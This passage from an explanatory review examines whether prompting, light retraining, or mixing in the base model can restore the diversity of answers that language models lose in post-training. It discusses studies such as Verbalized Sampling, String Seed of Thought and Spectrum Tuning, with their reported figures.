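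Part of the "Darth" story's novelty came from the test, because the forced token gave the model most of the idea. "Obsidian" gave it much less, and a token such as "The" would give it almost nothing.

The study also doesn't establish why the good tokens rank so low. Banayeeanzade and colleagues included some base models, but they list pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and safety training as possible causes and leave separating them to future work. Even before post-training, "Darth" may have ranked just as low among the tokens that could follow "In".

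## Can a different prompt bring it back?

Temperature and truncation don't change the model's ranking of next tokens, but a different prompt can. The main methods in this section give no examples of open-ended answers, so any valid answers must come from the model.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. In their example, the model responds to five separate requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke. When the prompt asks for five jokes "with their corresponding probabilities", the model writes five different ones, with probabilities between 0.07 and 0.18. The user can keep all five or have a program draw one according to the stated probabilities.

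The argument for the method starts with the extreme case of a model that always gives its most probable reply. If the user requests one joke, the model gives the most typical joke. If the user requests five, it still gives the most typical reply, but that reply is a list of five different jokes, because people rarely repeat an item in a list. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the user also requests probabilities, the most typical reply is a distribution close to the one the model learned in pretraining.

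The fact that lists usually contain different things is enough to explain why asking for a list of jokes produces more variety than asking for one. It is less certain that the list reflects the pretraining distribution, because a model could also write plausible probabilities from general knowledge. For example, it might give California a high probability because many people live there.

Zhang and colleagues tested this step on the 50 US states. They averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated in ten trials and compared them with a distribution estimated from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence between the two was only 0.12, whereas direct requests for a state mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas. The result is good evidence that Claude contains information about the relative prominence of all the states. It is weaker evidence that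 the prompt recovered the base model's distribution, because RedPajama is only a substitute for Claude's own training data, and how often the text mentions a state is not the same as how often a base model would name it when asked.

Models can also describe a distribution accurately without following it in their own choices, as in several studies reviewed by Misaki and Akiba (2025) in *String Seed of Thought*. Zhang and colleagues' results contain a similar gap. On 40 questions with known sets of answers, they counted how often each answer appeared in the models' lists and ignored the stated probabilities. By this count, the average KL divergence from the pretraining text was 3.50, compared with 14.43 for direct requests. A list normally names each answer once, whatever its stated probability, so pooling the lists flattens the proportions. Someone who needs the right proportions has to have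 a program draw from the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues did use the probabilities this way in one experiment. Models played a person deciding whether to donate to the charity Save the Children, and in one version a program picked each turn of the conversation from five candidates according to their stated probabilities. With Verbalized Sampling, GPT-4.1 simulated the donations about as well as a smaller Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the human conversations.

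### Poems, stories and jokes

For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of three tasks and collected 30 answers per prompt, five per request. They also tested asking for a plain list of five answers, without probabilities. The table gives the average semantic diversity across models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
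| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

In their paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. Direct requests for a story about a bear repeatedly produced an old bear ambling through a forest. Verbalized Sampling produced one story about a constellation that comes down to Earth and another about Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

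Plain lists alone produce most of the gain, about two-thirds of it on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. Human raters found that the probabilities mattered more in some tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, plain lists raised the rating from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only to 3.01.

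Verbalized Sampling increased diversity more in larger models, adding 9.6 points in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 6.4 in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard version of the prompt also lowered the judge model's quality scores, by 2.7 points for the larger models and 4.3 for the smaller ones. A version that asked the models to reason first avoided nearly all of this loss. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a chosen threshold, and lowering that threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied.

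The clearest comparison with a base model uses Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter versions to continue poems. The base model scored 45.4 for diversity. With direct requests, the score was 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, or 24% of the base level. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout and was still 67% of the base level after DPO. These figures are from the October 2025 preprint.

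The prompt therefore avoided nearly all of the further loss that DPO caused under direct requests, but the remaining third of the base model's diversity was already missing after SFT. This fits the theory reasonably well, because typicality bias enters through preference judgments and so gives no reason to expect that asking for probabilities would reverse the loss from SFT. Some of the base model's score may also come from incoherent poems, in which case the loss of diversity among coherent ones is smaller than a third.

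### Do the probabilities matter?

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because the method performed about the same as asking for all possible answers, "if not worse". The paper's measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of all the different answers divided by the best total that the same number of answers could reach. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it is the same as coverage.

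The comparison used two models, with the request either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The table gives diversity coverage, in percent, after 100 answers.

| | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed answers** | | |
| Llama 8B, user's message | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8 | 87.2 |
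| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| **Open-ended** | | |
| Llama 8B, user's message | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Asking for a plain list in the user's message beats Verbalized Sampling in the system prompt, its original position, in all four cases. Much of that advantage comes from the position. When both requests are in the same place, adding probabilities helps in some cases and hurts in others. The results support only the claim that probabilities do not reliably improve a request for every possible answer, which is narrower than the researchers' summary.

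Zhang and colleagues also found that the probabilities made little difference on their own questions with known answers. There, 100 attempts covered 67% of the answers with Verbalized Sampling, 64% with plain lists and only 10% with direct requests. They found a clearer benefit in creative writing, where they asked for five answers at a time. A request for every possible answer may already push a model towards unusual ones, leaving less for the probabilities to add.

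For simple facts, plain lists are enough to show that a different prompt can bring the diversity back. With the best prompt, all but the smallest of the models that Liu and colleagues tested found more than 90% of the answers to 23 questions, such as one asking for a country in North America. The models already had these answers, but standard sampling seldom produced them.

Long lists lower the average quality of answers to open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each of a set of real user requests and collected 50 answers from it. Asking for all possible answers instead of one at a time raised the average number of different answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered their average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Later answers in a list tended to be worse. On another set of questions, the average answer was about two-thirds shorter. Total coverage still rose,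 from 9.9% to 18.1%, so the lists produced more good variety overall, along with more weak answers to sort through.

### A varied list from a predictable model

A model generates each item in a list with the earlier ones in its context, and it normally avoids repeating them. Variety within a list therefore shows that the model can produce alternatives, but not that it would produce different ones in separate conversations.

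The usual measure of diversity, the average distance between pairs of answers, can hide this difference. Suppose a model replies to every request with the same five jokes in the same order. Six requests produce 30 answers, with six copies of each joke. Of the 435 pairs of answers, 75 are identical jokes and 360 are different ones, so the average distance between answers is 83% of the average distance between two different jokes on the list. A model that always tells the same joke scores zero, although both models are completely predictable.

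Measuring coverage over many requests reveals such a model, because it never produces a sixth joke. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that real models are more varied than this. On the open-ended questions, Llama 8B's coverage with plain lists rose from 16.2% after 100 answers to 26.1% after 200, measured against the same maximum. If it had kept repeating one list, coverage would have stopped rising.

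High coverage can still come from avoiding repeats rather than from random choice. If someone draws a US state at random 100 times, with all 50 equally likely, the draws include about 87% of the states on average, while one complete list includes them all. By listing the states, a model can reach higher coverage than a perfect random sampler even if it can't pick a state at random. The list may be better for a writer who wants ideas, but it doesn't provide the separate draws that a simulated survey requires.

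### Making the model roll its own dice

Misaki and Akiba of Sakana AI tested separate draws directly. Each answer comes from a new conversation, so the model has no access to its earlier answers. In their prompt, String Seed of Thought, they tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer.

A string can be useful even if the model writes it badly. Many models added up the numerical codes of the characters and used the remainder after division to choose an option. Suppose each character has an odd code 80% of the time, independently of the others. Choosing between heads and tails from one character would give an 80-to-20 split. With ten characters, the sum is odd or even with probabilities that differ from one half by only

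0.5 × 0.6^10 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters. They also prove a bound for another way of processing the string, known as hashing, which allows each character to depend on the earlier ones.

The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on choices with stated probabilities. One task was to answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o got the same score it would have gotten by answering "tails" in all 1,000 trials. The string reduced GPT-4o's mismatch with the target by 92%. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 was as accurate as a random number generator on this task and nearly as accurate as one on a weighted choice among nine options.

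The ordinary prompt gave GPT-4o the options and their probabilities, but the model lacked a way to turn them into separate random choices. DeepSeek-R1's choices also improved when each request included a new random string generated outside the model. This supports the idea that a model has too little room to randomise when it must answer in a few tokens, and that its one-sided answers need not mean the other options are missing.

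The method also works on open-ended questions, but the effect is smaller. Misaki and Akiba drew eight answers per question from DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of questions with many acceptable answers. On the hand-picked questions, an ordinary request for a diverse answer produced an average of 4.70 different answers, and adding the string raised this to 6.19. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 without the string gave 5.57. The higher temperature scored slightly better than the string on the benchmark's utility measure, which takes quality into account (6.03 versus 5.92). On a larger set of real user requests, the string increased the number of different answers from 3.39 to 5.25.

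In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 most often listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it tended to write a template and fill in the details using different parts of the string. With these procedures, the model itself makes separate draws from the alternatives, whereas Verbalized Sampling needs a program to draw from its list. But the proportions depend on the list and the arithmetic used to pick from it, so choosing evenly among ten candidates does not restore the uneven probabilities that a base model might have given them.

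The method requires a fairly capable model. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to do the arithmetic. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, sometimes used only the first character of the string. When it did, its choices kept whatever bias that character had.

### The gap that remains in stories

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared assistants with their base models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. A judge model labelled each story with a single word for each of eight features, including its location, its genre and the main character's name. The researchers computed the entropy of each feature's labels and averaged it across the features.

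They gave the assistants three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt was a request for one story. With the brainstorming prompt, the model produced ideas first and then wrote a story from them. The multiple-answer prompt was a request for several stories in one conversation, with an instruction to make them diverse. Both alternatives increased diversity, the multiple-answer prompt more than the brainstorming prompt, but the assistants in both families were still substantially less diverse than the base model.

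The gap in diversity between base models and assistants also grew with model size. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. The exception was Llama with the multiple-answer prompt, where diversity stayed roughly constant across sizes. The widening gap may help explain why larger models gained more from Verbalized Sampling in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If a larger assistant gives less varied answers to direct requests but contains more alternatives, a good prompt can bring out more of that unused variety.

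Springer and colleagues conclude that even the right prompt would not make the collapse disappear. Their experiments show this for one type of story and three kinds of prompt, none of which used Verbalized Sampling or a random string. They also describe many base-model outputs as poor or off-topic, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the result agrees with the Tulu comparison, in which the best prompt left about a third of the base model's measured diversity unrecovered.

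*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides more evidence that prompting alone does not recover all the diversity that changing the weights can. It puts some of the base model's original layers back into the assistant. With the same Verbalized Sampling prompt, the altered models gave more diverse answers to open-ended questions than the unaltered assistants in all three model families tested, while precision stayed high.

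A prompt could close the gap in entropy without bringing back the base model's stories. If a base model divides its stories equally among forests, castles, villages and islands, and a prompted assistant divides its own equally among offices, airports, laboratories and space stations, the two have the same location entropy but no location in common. To test for recovery, researchers would have to compare which locations each model uses and how often.

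Zhang and colleagues rely partly on West and Potts (2025) when they assume that base models have variety worth recovering. Springer and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that assistants can become less random and less creative than their base models. That evidence is a reason to look for a loss, but it doesn't show which answers a successful prompt should bring back.

### The part of the prompt that users do not see

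Chat software normally puts even a direct request inside a template, a fixed set of markers and labels that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Post-training uses the same template, so the model learns to behave as an assistant when the template appears.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, removed the template and gave the models only the instruction, leaving the weights unchanged. They tested five models on nine tasks at a temperature of 1, and the bare instruction produced more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, semantic diversity on the story-completion task ROCStory rose from 0.19 to 0.38. They also generated 1,024 news headlines with each type of prompt. The headlines generated with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction produced a broad mix that included sports,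 health and politics.

Replacing the exact markers with meaningless ones, or with plain words for "user" and "assistant", increased diversity only modestly, so the markers were not the main cause of the low diversity. The models apparently responded to anything that looked like a conversation. With the template in place, the spread of next-token probabilities was also narrower early in an answer.

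Telling a model to be diverse was an unreliable substitute for removing the template. On ROCStory, the instruction raised the semantic diversity of a small Llama model from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template raised it to 0.38. The instruction worked better than the bare prompt for travel recommendations, but it reduced the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

Removing the chat template changes the accuracy of the answers as well as their variety. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with a chat template and tested it with and without the template. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on two benchmarks.

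| | Base model | Fine-tuned, with template | Fine-tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26 | 39 | 24 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18 | 31 | 16 |

Without the template, the model performed much like the base model on both tests. It is therefore plausible that the template was suppressing some base-model behaviour that remained in the weights. It also means some of the regained variety is probably bad answers, since the diversity scores counted all answers regardless of quality. When a reward model chose the best of several answers to general requests, the version with the template still won more often.

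Few users of a consumer chatbot can remove its template, but they can change the format they request. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring a structured format also reduces the variety of answers. The study used 31 short requests, such as "Name a color" and "Name a dinosaur", and changed only the closing instruction, from replying in one word to using a particular format. An application that asks for structured answers may therefore reduce their variety even if its users never see the instruction.

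Yun and colleagues also trained a model on the same instruction data without any template. Its answers were more diverse than the template-trained model's on eight of the nine tasks, and it did better on GSM8K and on the general requests. This suggests that, at least in this case, part of the loss of diversity came from the format of the training examples rather than from the improvement in quality.

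## Can light retraining or mixing in the base model bring it back?

Even with the best prompt, the Tulu assistant's poems had about two-thirds of the measured diversity of its base model's poems. Retraining might bring out more, because it can change a model's behaviour far more than a prompt can. But if diversity rises after retraining, the model may have learned it from the new training rather than recovered what it had before.

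### Telling recovery from teaching

The evidence that retraining recovers suppressed variety is stronger if the gain in variety comes from very few examples or extends to tasks and answers absent from the retraining data. It is weaker if a model that never had the variety, such as a network with random initial weights, gains just as much from the same data.

The base model is also a useful comparison because it has the variety that post-training may have removed. Researchers can retrain the base model and the assistant on the same data, then test both on unrelated tasks. If post-training erased much of the variety, the assistant's outputs should still be much less varied than the base model's.

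### Learning the spread of human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT can give a model the same diversity as a human population. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C = Σ p(y)²

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

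The researchers retrained four assistants with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large surveys of social and political opinion. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then gave a question with lettered options. Each training example was one respondent's answer to one question. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains additional ones, here less than 1% of the total.

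Before retraining, three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the survey, while Qwen3.5-2B was already close to 1. The smallest training sets hardly changed the three collapsed models. Qwen3.5-2B got worse at first, with its ratio reaching 2.2 on the US General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

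Random error may help explain why a little training can reduce diversity. Suppose people split evenly between two options, and two training runs on small samples produce splits of 70–30 and 30–70. The two splits average to 50–50, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two random answers match) of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the people.

On the General Social Survey, three thousand examples provide about eight answers for each of the 376 questions and cover at most a sixth of the 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group in the test. The models must therefore have generalised from some groups to others. But the researchers held out respondents but not questions, and every prompt listed all the valid answers. A model could therefore bring its median ratio close to 1 by learning not to give one letter nearly all the probability, without recovering any answer that post-training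 had suppressed.

When trained on all the data (1.5 to 4.7 million examples per survey), the models also came much closer to the right proportions. The median share of probability on the wrong options fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. But that much data contained ample information about how people answer each question.

The study also includes a version of the control with a model that never had the variety. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small networks from random weights on an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly. More data moved these networks towards the language's level of diversity too. The control is not a close match, since the networks and the language were both much simpler than in the surveys, but a theorem in the paper supports the same point. If p is the target distribution and q is the model's, then

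|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The theorem holds whatever the model had learned before training, so matching the target's diversity cannot show that the model already had that variety.

A second experiment, on programming contests, has the same limitation, because the training data included solutions to the test problems. The four assistants each wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers used a ratio to compare the programs' structures with those of accepted human solutions. After retraining, the most collapsed model's ratio fell from 1.64 to 0.97, and an overly varied model's rose from 0.74 to 0.92.

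The experiments are good evidence that low diversity is not permanent in language models, which was the researchers' main question, but weak evidence that the assistants had kept the variety of their base models. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, and its simulated responses to surveys outside the training data became more realistic overall.

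### Varied data make varied models

SFT tends to reproduce the diversity of its training data. Springer and colleagues trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on more topics wrote stories about a wider range of topics. The same effect could explain a result from Karouzos and colleagues, in which a collapsed Olmo 3 model regained about 24 points of diversity when its training continued on broader data.

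Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately in *PRISM*. They retrained assistants on 10,000 prompts, each with several answers from different teacher models, selected to differ as much as possible. They also added random noise to the embeddings of certain tokens, so that the model could learn to use it to choose among the answers. On story prompts, the semantic diversity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 30.2 to 41.4. Training on the selected answers without the noise gave 40.1, so the data can account for most of the gain.

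Qwen's measured variety on the same prompts was 42.1 with Verbalized Sampling and no retraining, so prompting alone was enough to reach that level. Retraining mainly improved quality, which scored 51.0 out of 100, compared with 42.3 for Verbalized Sampling.

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) instead takes varied answers from the base model. The assistant rewrites some of these answers, and preference training then favours answers that add something different. If this works, it shows that training can put the base model's variety back into an assistant, but it would not show that the assistant had kept any of that variety.

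### Retraining on unrelated tasks

The strongest evidence of recovery comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, such as predicting individuals' opinions, drawing numbers from a distribution and writing poems in a given format. Each training sequence usually begins with a description of a task, followed by many answers to it in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers.

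The researchers took their training and test tasks from different data sources. They wrote 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, drew 100 answers per task at a temperature of 1, and counted the distinct valid answers. The table gives the average count for three families of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts contained a description of the task, three example answers, or both.

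| | Description | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Assistant | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Base model after Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Assistant after Spectrum Tuning | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

Given only a description, the base models scored poorly because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. The assistants' answers were mostly valid but repetitive. After retraining, the assistants produced nearly three times as many different valid answers as before. They produced 91% as many as the retrained base models when both were given only a description, and almost 100% as many when both were given only examples. If post-training had erased most of the valid answers, the retrained assistants should have fallen much further behind.

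Retraining also improved the proportions. On seven datasets outside the training collection, the researchers compared the models' probabilities with a target distribution, usually that of human responses. Retraining lowered the assistants' average divergence (zero is a perfect match) from 0.228 to 0.069. Base models scored 0.083 before retraining and 0.069 after.

The experiment has a good control for unseen tasks and a good comparison with base models. It used about 39,000 training sequences, which is far more than a few hundred but few compared with the 2.2 million examples in one SFT stage of Olmo 3. In a smaller run, base models trained on 3,900 sequences from the varied tasks produced 21.8 valid answers from a description, compared with 12.7 for base models trained on the same number of sequences from tasks with a single right answer. The varied tasks therefore contributed something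 beyond the format and the extra training. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with assistants. Some of the assistants' gain may have come from replacing the chat template, since Yun and colleagues found that removing it can increase diversity without retraining.

The test is also lenient, because it counts any change in wording as a different answer, and it provides little evidence about long texts. Human raters judged some open-ended answers, but only from a Gemma model that the researchers had retrained from its base version. That model produced a larger number of different usable answers than the ordinary Gemma assistant on both sets of prompts, but a larger number than the base model on only one set.

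The retrained base models performed about as well as the original base models on general benchmarks, and generally worse than the assistants. Sorensen and colleagues do not report whether the retrained assistants kept their other skills, so retraining may have recovered the variety partly by making these models behave less like assistants. Even so, the results suggest that on tasks with short, checkable answers, much of the missing variety was still in the assistants' weights.

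### Keeping the variety from the start

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of diversity by changing how they trained the base model. They used another language model to label each passage of the training text with short tags for features such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learned to write the tags before the passage. During SFT, it was trained to write answers that fit the given tags, but almost none of the training signal came from the tags. This was meant to keep the range of tags as wide as it was before SFT. When the finished model receives a request, it first writes tags and then an answer that fits them. In one example, its tags included Baghdad as a location and Mir Hussein as a character, and it then wrote a story about a woman called Amira who meets him.

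The table shows the average entropy of eight story features, such as genre and location, for three model sizes. The last row shows what share of the gap between ordinary SFT and the ordinary base model the method closed.

| | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tag method | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
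| Tag method, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of gap closed | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The figure of about 85% is for the largest model, whose accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost the same as after ordinary SFT. The result shows that SFT need not cause a large loss of diversity. But the method requires a new base model, so researchers cannot use it to test whether an existing assistant has kept its variety.

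Springer and colleagues also applied the tag-based SFT to an ordinary base model with 1 billion parameters. The trained model's entropy was 7.06, which closes only 23% of the gap, and they conclude that post-training alone cannot recover the diversity. But in this run the model also learned to predict the tags of the SFT answers, so it probably copied their narrow range. The run also started from a base model, not from an assistant whose diversity had already collapsed.

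The fourth row of the table gives better evidence of hidden variety. With the same weights, the 2.5-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 8.30 when it wrote tags before answering and 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT, when it answered directly. Anyone who tested only its direct answers would have concluded that most of the variety was gone.

### Mixing in the base model

Someone with both the base model and the assistant can combine them during generation, without retraining either. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of rules to decide which model supplies each token. One rule chooses the base model when the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, on the assumption that many continuations are then possible. Another chooses the assistant when the assistant's top token is punctuation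 or formatting.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3. After "The capital of Kenya is", the base model would likely give "Nairobi" a probability above 0.3, so the assistant would write the next token. After "Once upon a time, in", many words could follow and none might reach 0.3, so the base model would write the next token. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, which increases diversity but lowers quality somewhat.

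Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports that this method offered better combinations of diversity and quality than the alternatives tested. The dissertation describes the same method as the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* describes a related system in which the base model and the assistant take turns writing whole segments, and a third model learns when to switch between them.

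These results do not show that the assistant has kept any variety. If the assistant had lost every story idea but could still punctuate and finish a sentence, a mixture could still produce varied stories, because the base model would choose the settings, characters and events. The same objection applies to *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, which increased diversity by putting some of the base model's layers back into the assistant.

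*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) introduces conformative decoding, which gives the assistant more control. The assistant's probabilities determine which tokens survive truncation, and the base model influences the choice among them. Diversity rose significantly but modestly in every model tested except Llama 3.1 8B, where one measure fell. Peeperkorn and colleagues say the gains were modest because of the assistant's truncation, and that a looser cutoff adds diversity but lowers quality.

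Every token in these outputs had passed the assistant's own cutoff, so the assistant could in principle have written the same texts alone. This is slightly better evidence that some alternatives remain in the assistant, but the base model still helped select them. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants varied text. Access is a bigger problem, because many companies restrict the use of their base models.

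### Different stories with the same shape

Most of these experiments measure variety by wording, embeddings or simple labels. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, instead looks at emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls over a story) and types of opening in creative writing. Variety in both collapsed, even in a model trained with methods intended to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplified implicit preferences in the reward for certain arcs and openings.

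Researchers who claim to have recovered a base model's stories would need to compare emotional arcs and openings as well as settings and names. Two stories could be set in Baghdad and Seattle, with different characters and few words in common, yet both open by describing the weather and move from grief to acceptance. Their embeddings might be far apart, and an exact comparison of their wording would count them as different. Springer and colleagues' eight labels include genre and narrative structure but not emotional arc, and all their stories begin with "Once upon a time". An average over several features can also rise while one of them still varies little.

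## Was the base model diverse in the first place?

Comparisons between assistants and base models usually treat the base model's variety as the amount an assistant ought to have, even though the base model may give varied answers partly because it can't tell who is supposed to be writing. If each possible writer would give only a few answers, training the model to write as one helpful assistant would make its output more uniform even if the model could still produce every answer. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) goes further, arguing that models probably learn their uniformity during pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that post-training only reveals or magnifies it.

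### A mixture of writers

Pretraining text comes from a great many people, and a base model often has to predict the next word before the text has shown who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article had a single author and three types of author each wrote a third of the articles. When a small network trained on this text wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. The network had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it could imitate a particular author when the context identified one.

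Suppose three authors complete the sentence "Time is a ...". Each uses a favourite image 90% of the time. A base model trained equally on all three, with no evidence of which one is writing, gives the pooled answers in the fourth row of the table.

| | River | Thief | Healer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essayist | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Crime writer | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.5 |
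| Nurse | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.5 |
| All three pooled | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Pooled, after an opening typical of the essayist | 82% | 9% | 9% | 1.8 |

The pool is twice as varied as any of its members. Its entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer given the author) + I(answer; author)

The first part is the entropy of each author's answers, averaged over authors. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on who is writing. In this example, 36% of the pool's entropy comes from variation within each author's answers and 64% from uncertainty about which author is writing.

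In the last row, the text starts with a few words that the essayist is 20 times as likely to write as either of the others. The essayist's share of the mixture then rises from 33% to 91%, and rivers increase to 82% of the answers. The model's weights haven't changed, and a different opening would make thieves the most common answer.

This explanation works only if each writer varies less than the group, because otherwise identifying the author would have made no difference. The human answers in Murthy and colleagues' colour test suggest that real people do vary less than their group.

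Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The assistant's most common answers might then come from several writers and not match those of any one writer.

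### Teaching a model to write metaphors

Fortier and colleagues first measured how similar a model's answers are after each stage of post-training. They tested two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tulu 3 on 100 open-ended requests known to produce repetitive answers. For each request, they sampled 50 answers and calculated the average similarity of their embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT and from 0.81 to 0.84 in the finished models.

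Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already established after SFT, which fits the large losses of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found at that stage in Olmo 3. But the variety left in the Tulu models after SFT, measured as 1 minus similarity, fell by about a third during DPO. The comparison left out the base models because they don't reliably respond to requests, so it can't show whether SFT created the uniformity or exposed uniformity the base models already had.

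To separate these possibilities, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers expected the model to use. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

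The fine-tuned model favoured one image for most topics. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. It was less consistent for hope, where "compass" was the most common image. On average, a topic's most common image appeared in 39% of the outputs. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced this to 28% but did not change which images were most common. When the researchers trained the model to use a less common format, "Like [image], [topic] is", its images were similar but somewhat more varied.

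The training examples contained none of these favourites for these topics, so the preferences probably came from the base model. But besides the format, the model also learned to respond as an assistant from the 950 general examples. A model that had learned only to complete the sentence might have given different answers.

### Adding a metaphor to the training data

Next, the researchers tested whether SFT could make the model favour a new metaphor. They added one metaphor per topic to the training examples, retrained the model, and counted how often its outputs used the added metaphor.

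| Image added to the training data once | Share of outputs using it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1–12% |
| An implausible image involving food | The model did not learn it |

One of the food examples began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After training on it, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its outputs, and none of them used the food images. The researchers repeated the test with ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and again no outputs used the food images.

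Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up, the model learned to use the implausible food metaphor for time after they repeated it five to seven times in about 1,000 training examples. Commercial training sets can have millions of examples, so a stock phrase could easily appear in them more than seven times.

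The researchers regard even one example as a strong intervention, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. This is a reasonable argument that some preferences exist before SFT, but it doesn't show that SFT can't add others.

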